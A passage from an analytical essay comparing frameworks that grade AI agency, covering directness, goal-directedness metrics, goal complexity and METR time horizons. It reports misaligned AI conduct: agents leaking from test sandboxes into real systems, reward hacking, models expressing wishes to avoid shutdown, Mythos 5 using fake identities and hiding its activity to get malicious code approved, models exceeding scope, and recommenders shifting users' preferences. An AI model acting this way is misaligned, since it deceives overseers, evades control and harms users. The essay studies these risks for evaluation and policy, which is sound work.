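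When a chatbot persuades someone to donate money, and nobody reviews its messages before they arrive, its effect on the person's beliefs is direct and only the donation is indirect. On the most literal reading of Chan and colleagues' definition, the chatbot has no direct impact, because nothing happens unless the person changes their mind. But that reading treats the person in the chat, who is the system's target, like an engineer who is there to check the system and approve its commands. Chan and colleagues must want to count effects on beliefs, since they list manipulation of users' preferences and beliefs among the harms they fear from recommendation systems.

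Participants in this study were poor at detecting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel may therefore be relying on a human check that barely works when they give a mediated system a lower grade than a physical one.

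The efficacy grade is uncertain. An effect that mostly fades within months looks constrained, which would make the chatbot E.2, the same as ChatGPT-3.5. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that efficacy rises dramatically when companies build agents into services with hundreds of millions of users, and the matrix has no entry for the number of users. If the donation result held outside the study, a million conversations would raise an extra £213,000, or about 21p per conversation.

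### Simulations that leak

The simulated row applies only if the test's boundary holds, and the people who build a test can be wrong about whether it will. OpenAI was wrong before both the Hugging Face breach and the September incident with the public chatbot. The agents in the Hugging Face case were acting on a real company's systems with no person in between, but a grader working from the test plan would have put them in the simulated row, at E.3 or below.

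By contrast, GPT-6 Astra's attacks in the UK AI Security Institute's tests hurt nobody because the targets really were simulated. A grade for a simulated system is therefore partly a prediction about the boundary between the simulation and the real world, and it can be wrong even if the grader describes the model perfectly.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention in a footnote that safety researchers worry about capable agents escaping this kind of confinement, but they do not adjust the matrix for it. The adjustment would matter most in the top right cell, because an agent with comprehensive control over its environment is the most likely to find a gap in the boundary. The two halves of the grade are therefore not independent. Even a reliable boundary will fail if developers rely on it often enough. If one run in a thousand leaks, a developer should expect about five leaks in 5,000 runs.

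The cautious approach is to grade a test by what the agent could reach if the boundary failed, unless someone has tested the boundary against an agent at least as capable. This would make research on powerful models more expensive, including research meant to find dangerous behaviour before release. The added expense seems justified for a model that can attack other computer systems, but excessive for a program that plays Go.

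### When the human in the loop is nominal

A company can nominally lower a system's directness by adding an approval step, which may be just a single button. If the system is software that controls machinery, the button also moves it from the physical row to the mediated row and lowers its efficacy by a full grade. The EU AI Act applies similar reasoning, exempting some systems from its high-risk rules if they do not materially influence decisions.

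The reduction is justified only if the reviewer would stop a harmful action. A reviewer who handles 200 requests an hour has 18 seconds for each. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a system with the wrong objectives could use persuasion on the people who audit it. Their experiments did not test this, but a reviewer who depends on the system's explanation of a request is in a similar position to their participants.

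A company can test how well human reviewers limit a system's direct impact by planting harmful recommendations in the review queue and counting how many the reviewers stop. If they stop 60 of 100, then 40% of such errors take effect as if there were no reviewer. That percentage is a better measure of directness than the presence of a reviewer. A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because the recommendations may be good. The test result depends on what the company counts as harmful. A landlord's reviewers might easily catch planted rents that would lose money but miss all those that would overcharge tenants.

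### Grades for the four test systems

| System | Directness, as Chan and colleagues define it | Efficacy on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Low: a person reads the results and decides what to do | E.2 (constrained, mediated) |
| Factory robot | High, but only within the factory | E.3 (constrained, physical) |
| Rent-setting algorithm | Low if landlords really review prices, high if they accept them automatically | E.3 (intermediate, mediated) |
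| Coding agent with internet access and credentials | High | E.3 by analogy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or E.4 if live accounts count as physical |

Counting how many people use a system would raise a popular search engine from E.2 to E.3, the same grade as the robot, which is too high for a system that only ranks web pages. But ignoring the number of users would lower the rent-setting algorithm to E.2 and hide the harm that tenants allege. Scale should therefore be a separate entry beside the efficacy grade.

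The coding agent's grade is the easiest to change. It falls to about E.2 if the owner removes the agent's credentials and internet connection and an engineer has to run whatever the agent writes.

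## Goal-directedness and goal complexity

A thermostat ranks high on goal-directedness but low on goal complexity, because all of its behaviour serves one simple objective, keeping a room at a set temperature. A chatbot can rank high on goal complexity, because it answers hard questions about subjects such as tax law and chemistry, but low on goal-directedness if it treats each message as a separate task and pursues no goal across the conversation.

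Chan and colleagues grade goal-directedness, the degree to which a system "acts as if it is designed/trained to achieve a particular quantifiable objective". This definition concerns only how a system behaves, so a thermostat qualifies even though it has no desires. Shavit and colleagues grade goal complexity by how hard the system's goal would be for a human to achieve and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also grade goal complexity, but mainly by how many parts a goal has and how those parts depend on one another.

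The two later frameworks take goal-directedness for granted. Shavit and colleagues assume in a footnote that an agentic system can be modelled as having goals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put "no goal" at the bottom of their complexity scale, so a system that pursues a simple goal weakly gets the same grade as one that pursues it persistently. The difference matters for harm because the persistent system is more likely to bypass an obstacle that someone put there on purpose.

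### Complexity and generality

| Level | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No goal | No task in any domain |
| 1 | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One specific task, with no transfer to related ones |
| 2 | One goal that needs a more complex sequence of actions | Mastery of closely related tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | A goal broken into subgoals, each pursued fairly directly | Several domains that need different mental abilities |
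| 4 | Many subgoals that the system must balance and put in order | Most domains of human mental work |
| 5 | All of the above, plus generating its own goals and interpreting underspecified ones | All human mental tasks |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare a complex goal to a large maze with many choices at each junction. Competing criteria add complexity, as when a drone must search as much ground as possible while saving energy and avoiding hazards. Constraints of the form "achieve X without letting Y happen" also add complexity. A developer who makes a goal safer by adding constraints therefore also makes it more complex, so a high complexity grade can result from safety constraints as well as from an ambitious goal.

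The frameworks differ on what makes a goal complex. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put AlphaGo at GC.2 because winning is a single goal, however many moves it takes. Shavit and colleagues' first question is how hard the goal would be for a human to achieve, and AlphaGo would rank very high on it, since hardly any human could do what it does. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's version is more useful for deciding how to check a system, because it is easy to tell who won a game of Go but hard for people to judge whether an agent balanced several objectives well.

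Level 5 is less coherent because it combines interpreting underspecified objectives with generating goals, and an agent could do the first for years without doing the second. Chan and colleagues grade the ability to interpret underspecified objectives separately, and today's coding agents already have it to some extent. Generating goals concerns who sets them, and Shavit and colleagues generally have in mind systems that pursue goals humans define.

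Shavit and colleagues are similarly unclear about breadth, which they count toward goal complexity even though they call agenticness distinct from generality. They say that greater generality may "unlock" a system's ability to act as an agent in certain contexts, which suggests one way to reconcile the two claims. For example, organising a conference takes writing, arithmetic and some knowledge of contracts, so a system with only one of these skills cannot pursue that goal. But their example of higher goal complexity is a system that answers questions about both programming and law, which is more general than a classifier but has no larger goal that needs both skills.

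Breadth is better graded separately from goal complexity, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do, because the two inform different decisions. In their view, generality helps determine whether rules should cover one sector or several, whereas goal complexity affects how hard it is to verify that a system is doing what people want. However, their generality scale is flawed because level 2 requires mastery while level 3 requires only that a system operate successfully, so a system that does passable work in many fields can outrank one that excels in a few. Stating the minimum performance required at every level would fix this.

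### Inferring a goal from behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett into a formula. Dennett held that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict what it will do. The paper's measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), captures how much attributing goals improves those predictions.

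A researcher first writes down a candidate goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. For every average utility the system could achieve, the researcher then finds the most random behaviour that achieves it. This gives a set of models that range from hopeless to perfect at the goal and assume as little as possible about anything else. The score is the advantage that the best-fitting model has over blind guessing:

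MEG = max over *m* of E[ Σ ( log *m*(*a* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

Here *m* is one of the models, and *m*(*a* | *s*) is the probability it gives to the action *a* that the system takes in situation *s*. The number of available actions is *n*, the sum covers all the system's decisions, and E is the average over its behaviour.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the formula with a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. The utility is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. Blind guessing gives each action a probability of 1/2, whose natural logarithm is −0.69.

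| How the mouse chooses | Average log probability under the best model | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Always toward the cheese | 0 | 0.69 |
| Toward the cheese 80% of the time | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| At random | −0.69 | 0 |
| Always away from the cheese | 0 | 0.69 |

The mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores little more than a quarter of the maximum, because a model based on cheese-seeking still predicts its choices poorly. The mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, though they note that a minus sign could mark it. Without the sign, a high score is not evidence that a system is obedient.

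A thermostat that always switches correctly also scores 0.69 per decision, the maximum for a choice between two actions. But the scores add up, so a thousand such decisions would give it 693. To compare different systems, a regulator would need to divide each system's total score by the maximum possible for its set of decisions.

Even then, the measure does not fully separate goal-directedness from the difficulty of the goal. MacDermott and colleagues tested it on a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the goal area from one square to as many as four along each of two edges, the best possible agent's score fell. Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit because more kinds of behaviour achieve it.

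The choice of goal matters even more. Almost any fixed behaviour looks perfectly goal-directed if the supposed goal is to produce that behaviour, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model on its own text would reveal little. The score can also be misleadingly low if researchers leave out the outcome a system pursues. Researchers testing rent-setting software would have to decide whether to measure it against the landlord's revenue, the share of apartments occupied or the general level of rents in a city, and each could give a different score.

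### Whether models use the abilities they have

A mouse with a poor sense of smell might find the cheese only 80% of the time despite doing its best. MEG would give it 0.19, the same as a mouse with a perfect nose that often wandered off. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these cases. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and calculate it as:

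GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices would average 15 cm, the model's skill at measuring should allow 17 cm, and its towers actually average 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness score is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75. A model with worse measuring skills could build shorter towers and still score 1.

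The difficult part is estimating performance at full ability. Everitt and colleagues did this by testing each model on the parts of a task separately, then simulating how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each part equally well there. They used a text-based world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall, and gave the models four tasks:

| Task | What the model had to do |
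|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest two-block tower, using measurements with random errors |
| Cognitive effort | Work out how to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible |
| Plan and execute | Build those towers, despite a 20% chance of a random action and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia |
| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights in advance |

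Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025 and found that most did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but appeared to fall slightly short on the two tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was only the first step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more.

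The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait. Goal-directedness also differed from skill. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a tower as instructed, but did no better than the others when they also had to plan it. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, while telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

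A model may score low because it lacks persistence or because it is pursuing a different goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. The formula measures directedness only toward the goal in the prompt, so a model could score low because it is strongly directed toward a goal from its training.

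The results are also old for the field. Everitt and colleagues could not systematically test the reasoning models of the time, which often invented the environment's responses. They worked in a single toy setting and say that establishing the trait properly would ideally take hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains.

### Looking inside the model

A more recent experiment adds evidence from a model's internal activity. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, navigate grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. The model could see the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time. It chose a best possible move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding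 to the goal and the walls rather than merely following a learned preference for certain layouts.

To find out why the model made mistakes, Arghal and colleagues trained a small classifier to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstruction was blurry but usually placed the goal within about two squares of its true position. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. They conclude that many failures came from the model's poor internal map of the grid and did not show a lack of goal-directedness.

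This is a promising way to tell a confused agent from an indifferent one, but the figure calls for caution because, with only four possible moves, some wrong moves would match a blurry map by chance. Arghal and colleagues also altered the model's internal activity directly. This changed the model's choices only when they intervened in all layers at once, so they have not established that the decoded map guides its moves.

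### Proxies for goal complexity

There are no comparable experiments on goal complexity. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest several ways to measure it. The most practical is the length of the tasks a system can complete. Their more theoretical proposals do not work well.

One measure of goal complexity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest possible description of a goal and the conditions for achieving it. A goal with a short description can still be harder to achieve than one with a long description. "Cure Alzheimer's disease" is much shorter than a shopping list of 400 random items, but any delivery service can handle the list. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every input, so in practice researchers would have to estimate it.

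Another measure of goal complexity is Shannon entropy, which measures how unpredictable the possible goal states are. If a robot has to fetch a parcel from one of 1,024 equally likely lockers, the entropy is 10 bits. Whether a treatment cures a patient is a yes-or-no question, so its entropy is at most 1 bit. Entropy is the amount of information needed to identify the outcome, which has little to do with how hard the outcome is to bring about.

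Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also match their levels to complexity classes from computer science. Level 1 corresponds to P, the problems a computer can solve in time that grows only moderately with problem size. Levels 3 and 4 both correspond to NP, where a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly but may not be able to find one as quickly. Level 2 has no matching class, so the classes cannot be used to identify level 2 or to distinguish level 3 from level 4.

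The classes also describe how difficulty grows with the size of a problem, so they are a poor guide to the difficulty of any one task. Everitt and colleagues' problem of dividing blocks into equal towers is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in NP. There are more than 500 quadrillion ways to divide 60 blocks, but only 15 ways to divide five, few enough to try by hand. At the top of the scale, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention undecidable problems, which no program can solve in every case, so no AI system could reach level 5 by solving them.

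Testing the properties that the levels already describe would be simpler. Researchers could start with one goal, add subgoals and constraints one at a time, and record where a system's success rate drops below, say, 80%.

### Reward hacking

Chan and colleagues link goal-directedness to reward hacking, as when the boat circled for points and never finished the race. They treat reward hacking as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. The boat was goal-directed, since its behaviour was well organised around the score, but the score was a poor proxy for winning.

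A 2022 study by Pan and others found that larger models or longer training could lead to abrupt increases in reward hacking. A more capable system is better at finding ways to score highly that its designers did not foresee. To cause this kind of harm, a system needs enough ability to find a loophole and enough goal-directedness to use it.

Low effort on a user's task is weak evidence that a model will not exploit a reward. In Everitt and colleagues' 2025 results, most models did less than they could. But if training rewarded short answers, a model that measures each block only once may be pursuing that reward at the user's expense. Nobody has shown that this explains the results.

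GPT-6.1 Astra, which became more persistent but worse at staying within scope, fits the mechanism better. Exceeding a scope and exploiting a reward signal are different failures, but in both the system achieves its assigned objective while compromising something its principal wanted to protect.

More goal-directedness is not always better, even for the user. Everitt and colleagues note that many ethical principles depend on pursuing goals only partially. For example, making money is good, but not by fraud.

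### Instrumental goals

The second mechanism that Chan and colleagues describe involves instrumental goals, which are steps toward other goals. Getting money is useful for almost any purpose, and so is staying switched on, because a system can achieve little once it is off. A system might therefore seek money or resist being switched off even though nobody asked it to.

When Chan and colleagues wrote, the evidence consisted largely of statements generated by models. They cite a 2022 study by Perez and others in which a language model with more reinforcement learning (training by reward) more often generated text expressing a wish to gain wealth or to persuade its operator not to shut it off. They caution that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it.

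Later tests have recorded what models do. In the cybersecurity test that Fourie recounts, Mythos 5 used fake identities and disguised its earlier activity to help get malicious code approved. That is more serious than a model's answer to a survey question, but it shows a model taking steps to complete one task and does not show that models seek power in general.

Behavior that looks like pursuit of an instrumental goal can have another cause. In one version of their grid, Arghal and colleagues put a locked door in the way, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

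An agent that collects passwords or money might likewise need them for its task, or training might have made collecting them a habit. If collecting them is an instrumental goal, removing the reason for it should stop the behaviour, but this may not affect a habit. Researchers can tell the two apart by making the resource useless, as Arghal and colleagues did, and seeing whether the agent still collects it.

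MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent can affect its final target only through something intermediate, it will look at least as goal-directed toward the intermediate thing as toward the target. For example, if an agent can raise next year's profits only through this month's sales, researchers may be able to detect its goal from those sales without waiting a year. But the theorem also means that behaviour alone may not reveal whether the agent is pursuing sales for their own sake.

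### Grading the four test systems

| System | Goal-directedness | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Medium: it ranks pages by a measure of relevance | GC.1 | G.1 |
| Factory robot | Low if it repeats fixed movements | GC.1 or GC.2 | G.1 |
| Rent-setting algorithm | High if it calculates prices to maximise revenue | GC.2 | G.1 |
| Coding agent | High, but it varies with the model and the prompt | GC.4 | G.3 |

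A welding robot's grade depends on how it is tested. In normal operation, the goal of welding car doors predicts its movements perfectly, so it would score high on maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). But if a door arrives 10 cm out of place, a robot with fixed movements will still weld where the door should have been. Changing the robot's surroundings is therefore more informative than only observing it at work.

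The search engine covers every subject but does only one task, so it gets a low grade for generality. Someone who counted subjects instead of tasks would grade it much higher, and the scale does not clearly rule that out.

For the rent-setting algorithm, goal-directedness is a better warning of harm than goal complexity or generality. The software gets low grades for complexity and generality because it does one narrow job with one objective, but the harm that tenants allege comes from pursuing that objective consistently across many homes. Goal-directedness is still an incomplete warning, because software that set rents for a single building would get the same grade.

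## Long-term planning

Long-term planning, the last of Chan and colleagues' four characteristics, covers making "decisions that are temporally dependent upon one another to achieve a goal" and making predictions over a long time horizon. Decisions are temporally dependent if an early one changes which later ones are possible or sensible, as when the choice of a wedding venue limits the guest list. Chan and colleagues join the two abilities with "and/or", so a system can rank high with only one of them.

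A climate model can make long-term predictions but can't plan. It may project temperatures to 2100, but the people who read its projections make any plans based on them. A chess program can plan, for example by giving up a piece on move 20 to prepare an attack on move 25, but the game ends within hours and the next one starts from a fresh board. The word "long" in the definition applies only to predictions, so a plan of any length counts.

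The systems most likely to cause the harms that Chan and colleagues describe can both predict distant effects and choose a series of actions to bring them about. A regulator would therefore do better to replace "and/or" with "and", and to record separately how many decisions depend on one another and how far ahead the system takes effects into account. The regulator would record dozens of dependent decisions and a horizon of hours for the chess program, and no dependent decisions and a horizon of decades for the climate model.

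The definition also depends on what a system "is designed/trained" to do, whereas goal-directedness depends on how it acts. The difference matters when a model has abilities that nobody intended. Chan and colleagues use the term emergent agency for language models that were trained only to predict text but could carry out multi-step tasks. Read literally, their definition would give such a model little credit for planning. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that developers now train all major general-purpose models with reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. This narrows the gap between what models are trained to do and what they can do, but a grade based on behaviour would still be safer.

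### Time as one part of a complex environment

Shavit and colleagues treat long time horizons as part of environmental complexity rather than making planning a separate dimension. Environmental complexity measures how complex an environment a system can achieve its goal in. An environment is also more complex if it spans several domains, involves several stakeholders or requires several external tools.

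Combining these features hides differences that matter for oversight. An assistant that takes one minute to find a meeting time for six people, using their calendars, a map and email, ranks fairly high because it uses several tools and affects several people. A program that waters a greenhouse through a single valve for a year ranks high only on how long it runs. The assistant's mistakes will be obvious by the end of the day, but the greenhouse program could slowly ruin the soil before anyone notices.

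Shavit and colleagues rank a system that plays any board game expertly above one that plays only chess, because it can succeed in a far greater range of environments. This example doesn't involve time and is closer to generality than to planning.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat planning as part of goal complexity. They note that some definitions of an agent stress long-term planning while others accept any objective, however long it takes, and they decide that complexity is what matters. Their grades therefore do not distinguish a complicated plan for this afternoon from an equally complicated plan for next year.

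### Harms that appear late

Chan and colleagues call a harm delayed if its cause does not have an immediate impact, and systemic if it is embedded throughout society. People usually correct mistakes by noticing a bad result and changing the next decision, which works less well when results are delayed. If a system makes 1,000 decisions a day and their effects take 90 days to appear, it will have made 90,000 decisions before anyone sees the results of the first day. Other things will also have changed by then, so the cause will be harder to identify. Chan and colleagues also point out that analysing a single decision is unlikely to reveal the reasons for a whole series.

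A system can cause delayed harm without planning. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of the harms people suspect social media of causing, such as mental health problems and political polarisation, do not involve algorithms trained to act over long horizons, and that the evidence for many of these harms is mixed. A system that plans can produce delayed effects because they help its objective, whereas without planning they are side effects that may help or hurt that objective.

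### Recommenders trained on long-run engagement

Recommendation systems are the main example. Chan and colleagues cite Carroll et al. (2022), among other sources, for the claim that a recommender trained over a long horizon has an incentive to change its users' preferences, beliefs or psychology.

Suppose a user watches ten minutes of cooking videos a day. If the system shows angry political videos instead, she watches only eight minutes a day for the first 20 days, but then develops a taste for them and watches 15. Over 100 days, the two policies produce these totals:

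- Cooking: 10 × 100 = 1,000 minutes
- Politics: (8 × 20) + (15 × 80) = 1,360 minutes

A system trained to maximise today's viewing will keep showing the viewer cooking videos, but one trained to maximise total viewing over 100 days will switch to politics if it learns how her tastes respond. Nobody has to instruct it to change her preferences, because changing them leads to a higher total.

Carroll and others tested this idea on simulated users. They found evidence that the incentive exists and that a recommender can learn to act on it. They also found that penalising unwanted shifts in preferences could reduce them. But the researchers had to decide how the simulated users' tastes would respond to what they saw, so the results do not show how much a real platform changes real people's preferences. In 2023, Chan and colleagues described measuring this effect as an open problem.

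Chan and colleagues report that Meta, YouTube and Spotify had already deployed recommenders based on reinforcement learning. Shortening the training horizon may not be enough to prevent such systems from influencing users over the long run. Chan and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Krueger and others which found that even simple predictive algorithms can, depending on how developers train them, shift users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them. For example, a company might train ten versions of a recommender on daily clicks and keep whichever one retains the most users after six months. This process selects for long-run influence even though no version was trained to seek it.

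### How METR measures time horizons

The closest available measure of long-term planning is the 50% time horizon from METR, a Berkeley organisation that tests AI models. It is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. The measure already reaches policymakers. Bengio and colleagues, writing about an update to the International AI Safety Report, use human completion time to describe the complexity of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own.

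METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates the time humans need for each task. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years of relevant experience, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as possible. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as √(1 × 4), or two hours. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses expert estimates or times from its quality checks.

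Next, METR has the model attempt each task six times and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* adds that the curve uses the logarithm of human time. It can be written as:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *p* is the predicted chance of success on a task that a human completes in time *t*, and *b* is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon, *h*, is the value of *t* at which *p* is 1/2.

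A model can consistently succeed at some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and consistently fail at others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it puts at around two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Figures to November 2026

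*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. The earlier figures below and the one for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

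| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original suite; 27 minutes at 80% success |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (mid-2026) | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating |

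When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time horizon plot in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. On 20 November it published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new task suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

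*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold in a year. Faisal takes the task length and doubling rate from The Information, so they are less certain than figures from METR's own page.

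### Why a time horizon makes an awkward legal grade

A law that imposed extra duties on models with a time horizon above a threshold such as four hours would have to specify the success rate at which the horizon is measured, because Claude Opus 4.5 would be above that threshold at 50% success and far below it at 80%. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that a graph based on 50% success does not address reliable performance.

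The two scores for Claude Opus 4.5 determine the rest of its curve. They imply that *b* is about 0.58, which gives a horizon of about seven minutes at 90% success and about seven seconds at 99%. The last figure is unreliable, because METR says that measuring 99% reliability would take many more tasks, and very short ones. But the same model could have a horizon of hours, minutes or seconds, depending on the success rate that legislators would have to choose.

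The right success rate also depends on the purpose of the law. A hospital that wants to rely on a system needs a high rate, but a regulator worried about cyberattacks should pay attention to a low rate, because an attacker who can try a hundred times may need only one success.

Cheating causes even more trouble, because METR checks for reward hacking and must decide how to count the runs in which it finds any. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that decision changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20, and METR did not consider any of the figures robust. If a law set a threshold of 40 hours, the same test runs could put the model above or below it. Counting cheating as failure also lowers the grade of a model that cheats often, although regulators have good reason to worry about that model more.

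A tenfold increase in the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take humans, does not always reflect the same improvement in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they get longer for humans. It found that difficulty hardly changes between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A threshold between two and 30 minutes would be a poor choice, because a slight improvement could move a model across most of that range.

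Measured time horizons also depend on the tasks. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other areas, including self-driving and computer use, but often with less robust data.

Even within AI research, agents succeed less often on real work than on benchmarks. In its November 2026 update, *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success ranged by type of work from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from company data that agents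 reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The task lengths projected from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Part of that gap exists because METR bases its task times on contractors who are new to each project and therefore take longer than a researcher who already knows the code. The OpenAI figure also includes Naam's adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. Still, the gap is too large for a regulator to assume that a benchmark horizon applies to a deployed system.

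### Completing long tasks without planning far ahead

A time horizon measures task difficulty, and METR says explicitly that it does not measure how long an agent can act on its own. When agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than humans, so an agent may take only an hour or two on a task that takes a human eight hours.

METR requires some dependence between the steps of a long task. It would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could split the work. Debugging a complex system is closer to a long task in METR's sense, because each fix reveals new problems. But an agent can debug a program without planning ahead, by repeatedly fixing whatever error appears next.

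Greater reliability alone can lengthen an agent's horizon. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right and cannot recover from mistakes, it has an even chance of completing a task with 69 steps. At 99.5%, it has the same chance of completing one with 138 steps, so its horizon doubles even though it plans no better. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to agents becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use. Better reasoning may include better planning, but the horizon does not measure planning separately.

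METR's tasks also leave out much of what makes planning necessary. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real work: computers score every task, no other agents are involved, few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. Planning matters most when mistakes are permanent, because an agent that can try again has less need to think ahead.

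The November update partly addresses this. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks test judgement more than planning, but the two are related because someone choosing a research direction may wait years to find out whether it was right.

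A more direct test would tell a system about a future change and see whether its present decisions differ. For example, researchers could tell a coding agent that its program will have to handle a hundred times as many users in a week, a month or a year, and compare its decisions with those of agents that weren't told. The longest delay at which the warning still affects the agent's decisions would measure how far ahead it plans, regardless of how long the task would take a human.

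### Grading the four test systems

| System | Long-term planning, with "and" in place of "and/or" | Environmental complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Low: it usually treats each search separately | Low to medium: many subjects, but one kind of task |
| Factory robot | Low: engineers chose the order of its movements | Low |
| Rent-setting algorithm | Low if it maximises this month's revenue, medium if it maximises revenue over a year or more | Medium: many landlords and tenants |
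| Coding agent | Medium to high: many dependent decisions, but often over only hours or days | High: many tools and several domains |

A coding agent's grade for long-term planning depends partly on its memory. If it starts each task with no record of earlier ones, it can hardly pursue a plan that lasts for months. A developer who lets it keep notes between tasks removes that limit, even if its time horizon on METR's tests stays the same.

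For the rent-setting algorithm, the important choice is the period over which its designers add up revenue. A program that maximises this month's revenue may cut the rent on an empty apartment, while one that maximises revenue over several years may leave it empty for a few weeks to avoid a low rent for the whole lease. METR's tests would not detect this difference because the algorithm cannot attempt their software tasks.

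## Limited supervision and levels of autonomy

An agent may work for an hour without contacting anyone because it needs no help, because its developer gave it no way to ask for help, or because its user is away. People call all three autonomy, but the frameworks differ in which one they grade.

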